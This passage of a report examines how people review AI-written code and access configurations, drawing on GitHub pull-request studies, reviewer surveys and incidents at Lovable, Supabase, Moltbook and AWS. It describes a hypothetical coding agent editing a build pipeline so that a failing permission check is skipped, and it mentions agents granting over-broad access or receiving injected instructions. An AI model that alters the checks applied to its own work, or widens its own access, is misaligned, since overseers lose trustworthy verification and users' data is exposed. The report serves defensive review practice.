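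Participants in the same experiment also frequently switched between the generated code and the comments that had prompted it, apparently to check whether the two matched. This habit would work well for the backup policy. A reviewer could compare "let the job read the invoice bucket" with the list of permitted actions, which would give her a reason to question `s3:DeleteObject` even though the action looks normal in an AWS policy. She can do this only if the pull request includes the original request.

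Misplaced confidence could also last longer with configurations than with ordinary code, because excess permissions cause no errors.

Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers a job description and a policy with one unnecessary permission, then varying the label and the number of files to read. They would also need to include some correct policies to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. If each person made one decision, the researchers would need about 385 people per label reviewing flawed policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. For two labels, that is about 770 people, twice as many as Singh and colleagues had in total. Giving each person several policies would reduce the number needed, but someone who has just found one unnecessary permission will probably look for another.

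## What repository records show about review of AI-written changes

In ordinary work, a maintainer can merge a change without reading it, whereas participants in an experiment read the code because researchers ask them to. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, records who opened each pull request, who commented and whether anyone merged it, so researchers can see part of what happens to agents' changes in practice.

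Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from coding agents. Many studies use only a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), this subset covers December 2024 to July 2025, and OpenAI's Codex produced 21,799 of its pull requests. The agents studied are therefore more than a year old, and the averages mostly reflect Codex.

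### How often anyone responds

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests. People visibly took part in only 15.9% of the 33,596.

The result differs in repositories that contain both agent and human pull requests. AIDev includes 6,618 human pull requests but not their comments or reviews, as *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) notes, so Duma and colleagues collected the missing reviews from GitHub. The table gives shares of all pull requests in these repositories.

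| Who reviewed the pull request | Agent's pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, on the record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Here agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. But among the pull requests that were reviewed, just 8.1% of agents' had only human reviewers, compared with 25.2% of human ones.

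The two comparisons differ because the full subset includes many projects with unusual practices. Outside the shared repositories, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that 22 of the 2,807 repositories supplied half of the pull requests in the subset, and a single repository supplied 8,913. If one developer runs an agent in bulk on her own project, there may be nobody else to review the work. Comparing the 61.4% with the 34.5% for human changes would therefore mostly show differences between projects rather than between agents and humans.

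The shared repositories give the fairer comparison, though Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. In these repositories, about 70% of pull requests from each kind of author have no recorded comment from a person. This suggests that "trust after review" was often not the working rule for either. The figures don't show whether review by AI alone is good enough.

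### What counts as a review

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell whether anyone had read it. Some maintainers read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61.4%, by an unknown amount.

The records can also overstate review, because a person who writes only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as having reviewed the change. Duma and colleagues first tried to separate such remarks from comments that assess the code, but the two overlapped so much in wording and purpose that the researchers couldn't distinguish them consistently. They put both in one category, "human review", which also includes "done" and "thanks". A maintainer who spent ten minutes comparing the backup policy with the backup script can therefore look identical in these data to one who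 glanced at the title.

The researchers separated out comments that instruct an agent, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing test. In the shared repositories, these made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human ones. Without these and similar commands to automated tools, people left about 0.43 review comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. Although people took part equally often, they seem to have said less about the code itself when an agent wrote it.

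By contrast, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If a human-written change took an average of 2.0 rounds, a generated one would take about 2.2. But a study of conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed, so generated code could get longer discussions when people do respond and still get fewer comments on average.

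Extra review rounds are also hard to interpret. Reviewers may be more careful with generated code, the first version may contain more mistakes, or people may ask for more revisions because an agent delivers them within minutes. In each case, the number of rounds doesn't measure what share of the mistakes reviewers catch.

### Agents' changes to infrastructure files

For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests that changed Terraform, CloudFormation, Ansible, Puppet or Chef files between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025, but 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total.

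Barrak and colleagues divide pull requests involving agents into two groups, disclosed and silent. A pull request is disclosed if the agent's own account opened it or its description carries the agent's signature. It is silent if the only sign of an agent's involvement is a trace in a commit, such as the line "Generated with Claude Code". Most silent pull requests come from developers' accounts.

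| Source of the infrastructure change | Share merged | Difference from human changes in the same repository |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of an agent | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents' changes have the highest merge rate overall, but maintainers merge them less often than human changes in the same repository. Both can be true because developers tend to use silent agents in repositories where maintainers merge most changes. Maintainers merged 86.2% of human changes in repositories with silent-agent changes, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

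The larger gap for disclosed agents may not be an effect of the label alone, because a developer who submits an agent's work under her own name can read it first and discard the bad attempts. A label effect would fit with the reluctance towards machine-labelled changes that Huang and colleagues found, but if the label alone put maintainers off, it should have lowered Claude's merge rate as well as Copilot's. Copilot's infrastructure changes had a merge rate of 86.6% when a developer submitted them and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself, while Claude's two rates were nearly the same (88.3% and 89.8%).

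Barrak and colleagues also looked at permissions, which matter most for the backup policy. They used a language model to mark changes that expanded effective access, then checked samples by hand. An estimated 14.2% of silent-agent changes broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human changes and 9.5% of disclosed-agent changes, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. Of the agents' changes that added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions.

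Broader access isn't necessarily excessive, since a new backup job needs permission to read the bucket it backs up. But a reviewer would have to check whether the job needs all the access it gets. Maintainers merged silent agents' permission-broadening changes 1.6 percentage points less often than human ones in the same repository (95% interval from 3.5 points less to 0.3 points more), so they don't seem to hold this kind of generated change to a much stricter standard. The merge records don't show how many of the permissions were unnecessary.

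### Flaws in matched infrastructure changes

Barrak and colleagues also provided a human baseline, which most scanner results for generated configurations lack, although they studied a different kind of flaw. They paired agents' Terraform changes with human changes from the same repository, made at most 90 days apart, and compared 2,645 pairs that concerned AWS. A program looked for six "sustainability smells", patterns that may waste resources or make infrastructure hard to manage, such as oversized machines or logs that nobody deletes. The most common smell was keeping Terraform's record of what it has built on a local disk instead of in shared storage.

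Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their changes and people in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.25), so a large difference in either direction is unlikely. The type of task mattered far more than who made the change, since 39.4% of agents' changes and 39.8% of people's introduced a smell when they created new infrastructure, while changes to existing settings rarely did.

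If excess permissions followed the same pattern, $p$ would be about equal for agents and people working on the same project, and the main quantitative argument for a stricter standard for agents would no longer hold. That pattern is doubtful for permissions, because a missing storage setting is a matter of project convention, which an agent can copy from neighbouring files, while the right permissions for a job depend on what that job does. Undetected agent use in the "human" group would also make the two groups look more alike.

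### Changes to the pipeline that does the checking

Agents also edit build pipelines, the automated steps that test and deploy each change. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, and in most of these the infrastructure was a build pipeline.

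They matched each of these to a pull request in which the same agent changed only application code, in a similar number of application files. The table gives the share of pull requests merged without a comment or review from anyone except the author.

| Pull requests | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
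| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In AIDev, maintainers reviewed changes that touch the pipeline slightly more closely than other changes. In MOSAIC-3M, they reviewed pipeline changes less closely, but the sample had only 80 pairs and the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.052$).

The two datasets also differ on merge times. In AIDev, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for pull requests with infrastructure and 3.5 hours for those without. The median gap within matched pairs was only 0.84 hours, so long delays for some pull requests account for much of the difference. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant difference. In both datasets, agents' combined changes that nobody commented on had a median merge time of about half an hour or less. Someone could read a short change in that time, but the data don't establish that anyone did.

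Among pull requests from outside contributors, who can't merge their own changes, agent-written ones were also reviewed less often than human-written ones. In MOSAIC-3M, 63.6% of these agent-written pull requests had a review, compared with 82.7% of the human-written ones. Soualhi and Suleiman express this as a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review, though the share reviewed was only about 23% lower. They adjusted for size and popularity but did not compare pull requests within the same repository, so some of the gap may reflect differences between projects, as it did in Duma and colleagues' data.

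Unreviewed pipeline changes are a particular problem for a company that relies on automatic checks. Suppose the pipeline compares every access policy with a list of what each job needs. A coding agent changes the backup policy to `s3:*`, the policy fails the check, and the agent edits the pipeline file so that the check skips the policy's folder. The pull request now passes. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification, because the change alters the check applied to it. They recommend requiring someone other than the author to approve any change to pipeline files. Without such protection, a company that treats an agent's work as "untrusted by default" can end up trusting the agent without having decided to.

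### Whether maintainers turn away the flawed changes

Merge rates would be more useful if maintainers mostly merged sound changes and rejected flawed ones. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide data that can test this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They selected 675 security-related pull requests from AIDev and ran Semgrep, which scans code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after the change. The change introduced at least one new finding in 104 cases (15.4%).

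Maintainers had merged 354 of the 675 pull requests and closed 219 without merging. By the paper's counts, 51 of the merged pull requests (14.4%) and 29 of the closed ones (13.2%) had a finding. Of the pull requests they decided on, maintainers therefore closed 36% of those with a finding and 39% of those without. If each finding were a real flaw and every other change were sound, $d$ would be 0.36 and $f$ would be 0.39, about the same as if maintainers had closed pull requests at random.

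Although these changes were meant to improve security, whether one was merged gave almost no information about whether Semgrep, a standard scanner, would flag it. This doesn't mean that the reviewers were guessing, since Semgrep raises false alarms and misses real flaws, and maintainers close pull requests for many reasons besides security. The most common finding was a text-matching pattern that can run very slowly, which a maintainer might reasonably accept.

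Configuration changes had a relatively high merge rate. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* covers 1,293 security-related pull requests that two researchers identified by hand in the same AIDev subset. Among those that had been closed or merged, maintainers merged 70.1% in the configuration and compliance category, which includes access rules and security settings, compared with 53.9% of vulnerability fixes. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers approved configuration changes with little scrutiny.

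Differences in which agents wrote the changes account for nearly half of the 16-point gap, calculated roughly from the published shares. Maintainers merged 86.6% of Codex's security changes but only 49.6% of Copilot's, and Copilot wrote about half of the vulnerability fixes but few of the configuration changes. The configuration category also has only 134 pull requests, so its merge rate has a margin of error of about 8 points.

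The same ranking appears for ordinary bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports merge rates of 81.6% for Codex, 42.4% for Copilot and 42.9% for Devin. A higher merge rate doesn't necessarily mean a better agent, because developers run Codex directly and can discard a poor result, while Copilot often takes an assigned task and opens the pull request itself, so its failures are more likely to become public.

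### Missing labels and missing drafts

Comparisons between agents and people depend on knowing who wrote each change. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 (16%) of AIDev's 6,618 "human" pull requests because automated accounts or AI agents had created them. Among Barrak and colleagues' infrastructure changes, undisclosed agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. That ratio is a lower bound because a developer can use an agent that leaves no trace.

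Mislabelling usually makes agents and people look more alike. If agents wrote a fifth of the changes labelled as human, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.

Repository records also omit errors that are fixed before the code is committed. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, kept the full transcripts of the sessions in which Claude wrote a 21,000-line program, including its tests. In 14.3% of the steps that generated code, the tests later caught a real error before it entered the project's history. Pull requests therefore contain only the errors that remain after an agent has corrected its own work, which can remove many ordinary bugs but few excess permissions.

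### Twice the changes and the same revert rate

Public projects differ from companies, which can require an approval before every merge. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported a study of AI-assisted work by 802 developers at one firm. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline number, while the merge rate and the rate of reverts (later changes that undo merged ones) stayed flat.

The flat merge rate is reassuring only if review stayed as good as before. As an invented example, suppose 10% of changes have a flaw ($p = 0.1$), reviewers catch half of those ($d = 0.5$), and they reject 10% of sound changes ($f = 0.1$). The merge rate is then 86%. If $p$ rose to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the merge rate would fall to 78%, so a flat rate is evidence against a rise in flawed changes alone. But if reviewers also became busier and caught only 23% of flawed changes, the merge rate would stay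 at 86%, and the share of approved changes with a flaw would rise from about 6% to about 27%.

The flat revert rate helps rule out some of these cases. People revert changes that break a build or crash a service, so the rate would probably have risen if AI tools had made such failures much more common. Even at a flat rate, though, doubling the number of changes roughly doubles the number of reverts.

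The revert rate is close to useless for measuring excess permissions, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing the change. Suppose that 2% of merged changes visibly break something and 3% grant too much access without anyone noticing. If the second figure triples to 9%, the revert rate is still 2%. Even an engineer who discovers `s3:*` in the backup policy probably won't revert the change that introduced it, since that would stop the backups. She will edit the line instead, and the firm's statistics will count her correction as another merged pull request.

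## What reviewers say about trusting AI-written changes

Merge records show which changes maintainers accepted, but rarely why. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 reviewers from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI systems. Most respondents knew both kinds well. For AI-written pull requests, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten and 49.4% had reviewed more than forty.

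The researchers emailed developers from open-source projects, including some known to receive agents' pull requests, and posted the survey on LinkedIn. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages don't describe developers in general. They are more useful for comparing what the same person said about the two kinds of change.

### Lower trust and a higher bar

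Before inspecting a change in detail, 52.7% of respondents had high or very high trust in human-written code, compared with 15.5% for AI-written code. Most respondents (64.9%) gave AI-written code a lower trust rating than human-written code, while 24.3% gave both the same rating and 10.9% gave AI-written code a higher one. The gap was about the same for junior and senior reviewers.

Respondents also reported handling doubt differently. The survey asked what reviewers would typically do when they think a change is probably fine but don't have time to confirm it, such as `s3:DeleteObject` in the backup policy.

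| What the reviewer would do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Withhold approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The remaining 5% or so said it varies. The share who would withhold approval was 24.5 percentage points higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but the share who would approve despite the doubt was only 14.3 points lower. Many reviewers would therefore hold up both kinds of change, but ask a human author for evidence and simply block an AI-written change.

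Reviewers also gave different answers about what convinces them to approve human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%), while 28.5% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, only 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning.

Yet respondents also said they use tests more to check complicated logic when AI wrote it (65.0%) than when a human did (52.1%). Rahman and colleagues argue that these answers are consistent, because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough to justify approving it. A generated test may repeat a mistake in the generated code. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that the backup job should delete old invoices, it may write a policy that allows deletion and a test that passes when deletion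 works.

It makes sense to rely less on tests for access policies, whether a person or an AI wrote the change, because ordinary tests don't reveal excess permissions. But reviewers can only reason through the cases they think of. In one of Braz and colleagues' experiments, most reviewers missed the case of a negative number of vacation days.

The survey's design may exaggerate these differences. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first. Someone who has just reported high trust in human-written code may choose a lower answer for AI to express a contrast they wouldn't otherwise have thought about. Some wording also changed between versions. For example, 72.5% said the author's familiarity with that part of the system affects their trust in a human-written change, while 44.1% said the prompter's familiarity affects their trust in an AI-written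 one. Authors and prompters have different roles, so the drop isn't purely an effect of AI authorship.

### Who can back the claims

Rahman and colleagues interpret their results as a problem of "evidence ownership", meaning that reviewers want to know who can back up the claims made about a change. If a human author writes in a pull request that "this policy only lets the job read invoices", she can usually explain how she knows. When an agent wrote both the policy and the sentence, perhaps nobody at the company knows whether the claim is true.

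The reasons reviewers gave for pausing a review support this interpretation. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% of reviewers stop and ask for more information about an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. The percentages for technical reasons hardly differed. For example, missing or weak tests would stop 46.9% of reviewers on an AI-written change and 47.7% on a human-written one.

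Reviewers seem to want someone who understands the change, not just a name to contact. The share who would find the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" useful rose from 16.3% for human-written changes to 33.9% for AI-written ones. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner stayed about the same (13.8% and 12.6%).

The person who prompted the agent only partly takes the place of a human author. For AI-written changes, 57.5% of respondents said the prompter's expertise affects their initial trust, compared with 32.3% for the AI tool's reputation. But only 50.0% would ask the prompter to clarify complicated logic, while 70.9% would ask a human author. Reviewers may hold the prompter responsible without expecting them to know why the code works.

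The survey doesn't show that changes with a clear owner are safer. An engineer can paste "I can explain and maintain this change" into a pull request without having read the policy. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend that submitters also say which claims they personally checked and what evidence supports them. For the backup policy, an engineer might write that she compared the permitted actions with the calls in the backup script and found only listing and reading. A reviewer can repeat that comparison without trusting the engineer or the agent.

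### What reviewers say about security-sensitive code

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports answers to further questions, apparently from the same survey, so its results aren't independent confirmation. The number of respondents, their countries and the number of excluded responses are identical.

In one set of questions, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of the eight types of change.

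| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written | Gave both the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 30.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 44.8% |
| Authentication and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 78.2% |

Very few respondents would accept an unexplained change to security-sensitive code, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and more than three-quarters gave both the same rating. Some may have given human-written code the lowest rating, so they could not rate AI-written code lower. As before, the question about AI-written code came second, and it referred specifically to human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

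These answers are the closest the survey comes to access policies, but they probably overstate how cautious reviewers would be with configurations. Respondents knew from the survey that the code was security-sensitive, but in a real review they have to notice this themselves. The one-line Terraform change that adds the payroll bucket to the backups, for example, looks like routine maintenance.

Some respondents wanted their teams to identify such changes in advance. Of 171 usable suggestions for team guidelines, 15.2% were to send risky changes to a suitable person or group. One respondent would require "a domain owner review" for AI-written changes that touch authentication, permissions or secrets. In a third of the suggestions, respondents asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for reversing a database migration.

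### Concerns that developers raised unprompted

Dorner and colleagues asked 100 developers how they expected code review to change over five years, without focusing on AI. The survey didn't measure how many developers distrust generated code or how many check it. It is independent of Rahman and colleagues' work, though SAP, Ericsson and JetBrains employ some of the survey's researchers and supplied many of its respondents.

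Rahman and colleagues' questions didn't contrast human and AI authors, but many respondents brought up AI anyway. Several said that people would have to remain responsible for generated code, partly to avoid lawsuits. These answers suggest that the questions didn't create the concern about accountability. Respondents also expected to review more configuration files in five years than they do now.

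### Trusting the model or the system around it

A reviewer can distrust a model and still use it every day. In eighteen interviews from March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues found broad agreement on what makes a system trustworthy. A telecom architect said it should deliver what people expect, "nothing more, nothing less". The backup policy with `s3:*` doesn't meet that definition because it allows every S3 action, which is more than a backup needs.

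The interviewees disagreed about how to establish such trust. Some measure a system's results in use, while others rely on staged tests and formal quality checks. A defence architect would accept some variation in a system's answers as long as they stay within a margin of error, and would monitor the system for drift. Others assume that the model is unreliable and trust the architecture that contains it instead.

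The head of a national government's digital platform described the containment approach most clearly. His team follows a rule he calls "zero trust LLM": software masks citizens' personal data so that the model never sees it. He would presumably tell a survey that he doesn't trust the model, but that answer alone would misrepresent how his organisation works, because about 94% of its development staff use generative AI daily.

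Containment is harder when the model writes security configurations, because access policies and firewall rules are often part of what limits the damage from a mistake. If a coding agent writes the rules that limit what a backup job can do, the company can't rely on those rules to contain the agent's mistakes. It needs another barrier that the agent can't edit, such as a separate rule that denies every request from the backup job to delete an invoice. That rule would protect the invoices even if the agent gave the job every S3 permission (`s3:*`).

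Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks. The interviews show that organisations take these different approaches but can't show how common each one is.

### Why stated distrust may not show up in decisions

Most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they trusted AI-written changes less, but Singh and colleagues found no statistical support for the idea that an AI label affected whether people accepted a code revision.

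Reviewers' survey responses may reflect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A professional reviewer may not want to admit that she approves generated code as readily as a colleague's, and she risks nothing by saying she distrusts it. But the survey was anonymous, and not everyone gave the cautious answer. About 35% of respondents reported equal or higher trust in AI-written code, and half gave the same reason for approving both kinds of change. Some of the reported difference could still come from people trying to sound careful.

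Another explanation is that the survey and the experiment measured different things. In the experiment, Singh and colleagues asked about specific revisions, while a survey respondent who thinks of "AI-written pull requests" may remember large changes from strangers who couldn't explain them. In open-ended answers, 40.5% of respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 26.6% mentioned the size or volume of changes. A reviewer could distrust such pull requests for good reasons and still treat two identical short revisions the same way when their labels differ.

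The available choices also differed. Singh and colleagues' participants could only accept or reject a revision, whereas survey respondents could also ask for evidence or consult a colleague. If we count every response except immediate approval as a rejection, the survey's difference shrinks from 24.5 points to about 14. That difference applies only to changes the reviewer has an unresolved doubt about. If half of an experiment's participants had such a doubt, a 14-point effect among them would appear as 7 points overall. An experiment with 385 people has a margin of error of about 10 points by the rough calculation, so it could easily miss an effect that small.

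This explanation fits the evidence best because it reconciles the two results without assuming that respondents were insincere. It also means that a company can learn little from the survey about the effect of only adding a label to its pull requests.

The third explanation is that reviewers mean what they say but become less careful when they have too much to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 57.7% of respondents reported a moderate or significant increase in pull requests they had to review since AI-written ones became common. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who said "they're skimming, not reading" about an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint (a work period, usually one to four weeks).

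This fits Agarwal and colleagues' theory that a heavy load can undo the extra care that scepticism brings. But the theory is based on articles and Reddit threads that over-represent early adopters and companies promoting their products, and some of these sources may be AI-written. They therefore can't show how often people become less careful.

Repository records give conflicting evidence. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less as they continued to review it. But in their own analysis of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. Both findings could be true if more projects began to review agents' changes while individual reviewers became less thorough.

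The second trend also depends on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

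Workload probably doesn't explain Singh and colleagues' result, because their participants didn't have weeks of accumulated pull requests to review. It could still explain why a team's practice differs from its stated rules. A company can check its own records for such a difference. If its reviewers say they withhold approval while a doubt remains, very few merged changes should contain an unanswered question from a reviewer, even in the busiest weeks.

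## Reported failures of AI-generated configurations in live systems

Failure reports, unlike surveys and merge records, cover what happens to a change after deployment. The best-documented ones about AI-built software concern the rules that decide which rows of a database each visitor may read, a setting much like the backup policy.

### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions and usually stores their data with Supabase, a database hosting company. In a typical Lovable application, the visitor's browser queries the database directly, without an application server to decide what each visitor may see. The browser uses a key that anyone can read in the page's code. Supabase intends this key to be public because the database is supposed to protect the data with row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each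 visitor may read or change.

For a table of user profiles, the rules could look like this, adapted from an example in Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026):

```
alter table public.profiles enable row level security;

create policy "users can read their own rows"
  on public.profiles for select
  to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first line blocks visitors from accessing the table. The rule below it lets logged-in users read the rows that carry their own ID. If both are missing, the application still works because its pages request only the current user's row, but a visitor can get every row by editing the request.

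In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this flaw on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. In March 2025 he changed one query and received the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and altered the database requests on each homepage in the same way. They found inadequate rules in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. Palmer works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but other researchers later found the same problem on a larger scale.

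Palmer doesn't indicate that anyone reviewed the rules before these sites went live, and he suspected that many users didn't fully understand row-level security. If nobody read the rules and they passed no checks, the sites followed neither "trust after review" nor "untrusted by default".

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem on Twitter and then deleted its posts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The entry also records that Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

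### Which step would have stopped the flaw

In April 2025 Lovable released a "security scan", and in May Palmer retested Linkable, which a Lovable employee was then maintaining. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified him as logged in, the database returned everything. He could also write to it, and added a record that marked him as having paid the site's fee.

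Linkable therefore had two versions of the flaw. Palmer reports trying only the requests without a login. The results for the other steps in the table below are inferred from his description.

| Step | March: no rule on the table | May: rules hold only for logged-in users |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the application's code | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Scanning for tables that have no rule | Catches it | Misses it |
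| Logging in as a second user and asking for the first user's rows | Catches it | Misses it |
| Trying to read and write without logging in | Catches it | Catches it |
| Keeping new tables closed until someone grants access | Stops it, unless someone opens the table to everyone | Stops it, unless someone opens the table to everyone |

Even a careful reader will struggle to find the fault in the March version, because every line of the application can be correct. The fault is a missing rule that belongs in a file the reader may not have open. The reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues had similar trouble noticing the missing check on vacation days. A reader who starts from a list of tables and asks who should be able to read each one is much more likely to notice the missing rule.

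According to Palmer, Lovable's scan checked only that a rule existed, not that it was correct. Such a scan would pass a table whose single rule lets anyone read everything in it. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reports that the security firm UpGuard found exposed databases whose developers had turned on row-level security but got the rules wrong.

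Testing with a second account is the obvious way to check for this kind of flaw, and it would have caught the one in March. In May the test would have passed despite the flaw, because both test users would have been logged in. Sending a request without logging in is the only test in the table that catches both versions, and it takes about a minute.

People who have never heard of row-level security won't run that test, which is the argument for a safer default. Supabase used to make every new table in a project's standard area automatically reachable through its programming interface (API), with permission to read, add, change and delete rows. It explains that when it launched, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security during the review. Agents now create tables too, often with nobody reading the change. Supabase's default relied on that review, so the company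 changed it once the reviewer was often missing.

In an earlier fix, Supabase had turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its visual editor. But according to Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026), UpGuard found that the fix did not cover tables created through the API, which AI assistants use to work with Supabase.

Under Supabase's newer default, a new table stays closed to the API until someone explicitly grants access, however it was created. Supabase applied this default to new projects from 30 May 2026 and scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so the change doesn't protect sites that are already exposed.

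An agent can also undo the new default by following the database's error message. When an application requests a closed table, the database returns an error along with the command that would open it. In Supabase's example, that command opens the table to visitors who haven't logged in. Supabase presents the hint as a way for agents to correct themselves, and tells developers to grant access, turn on row-level security and write the rules as a unit. But an agent that only grants access gets no further error, and the application works even though the agent has recreated the March flaw.

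### Moltbook's repairs

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X that he hadn't written any of its code. The security firm Wiz browsed the site as an ordinary visitor would and found its Supabase key within minutes. The database had no row-level access rules, so the key gave access to all of it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million tokens that a stranger could use to take over the agents' accounts. Some messages included working credentials for other services, which users had shared because they thought the conversation was private.

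Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The team had secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that anyone could still edit any post. After the team fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. The team finished the repairs at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then.

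Three hours is quick, but anyone who checked the first repair by trying to read the three secured tables would have found nothing wrong, because the remaining faults were in other tables and in write permissions. Write access could have done more damage than the leak, because agents read the posts and an attacker could have inserted instructions for them into a popular one.

Moltbook has the strongest evidence of AI authorship among these cases, but that evidence comes from a founder's post about code, and he didn't say who set up the database. The same AI tools probably did, though Wiz doesn't establish this.

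### The AWS interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*.

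Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It has not published its internal report.

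None of these accounts identifies who wrote the role, so the interruption can't be counted as a failure of a generated configuration. Both explanations could also be true, because an agent may use permissions that the role should never have included. Deciding whether the agent mattered would require knowing how often engineers with the same role cause similar outages by hand.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This lets a person stop the agent before it does damage, but it doesn't narrow any role that is already too broad.

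### Passwords in the source code

Another fault at Lovable, this time in the company's own platform, became public in April 2026. It let people read other users' chats and source code. Lovable had closed off this access in December and accidentally reopened it in February, according to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*. Nobody has shown that an AI system wrote the change that reopened it. An access test in December would have passed, which shows why a company has to repeat the test after every change.

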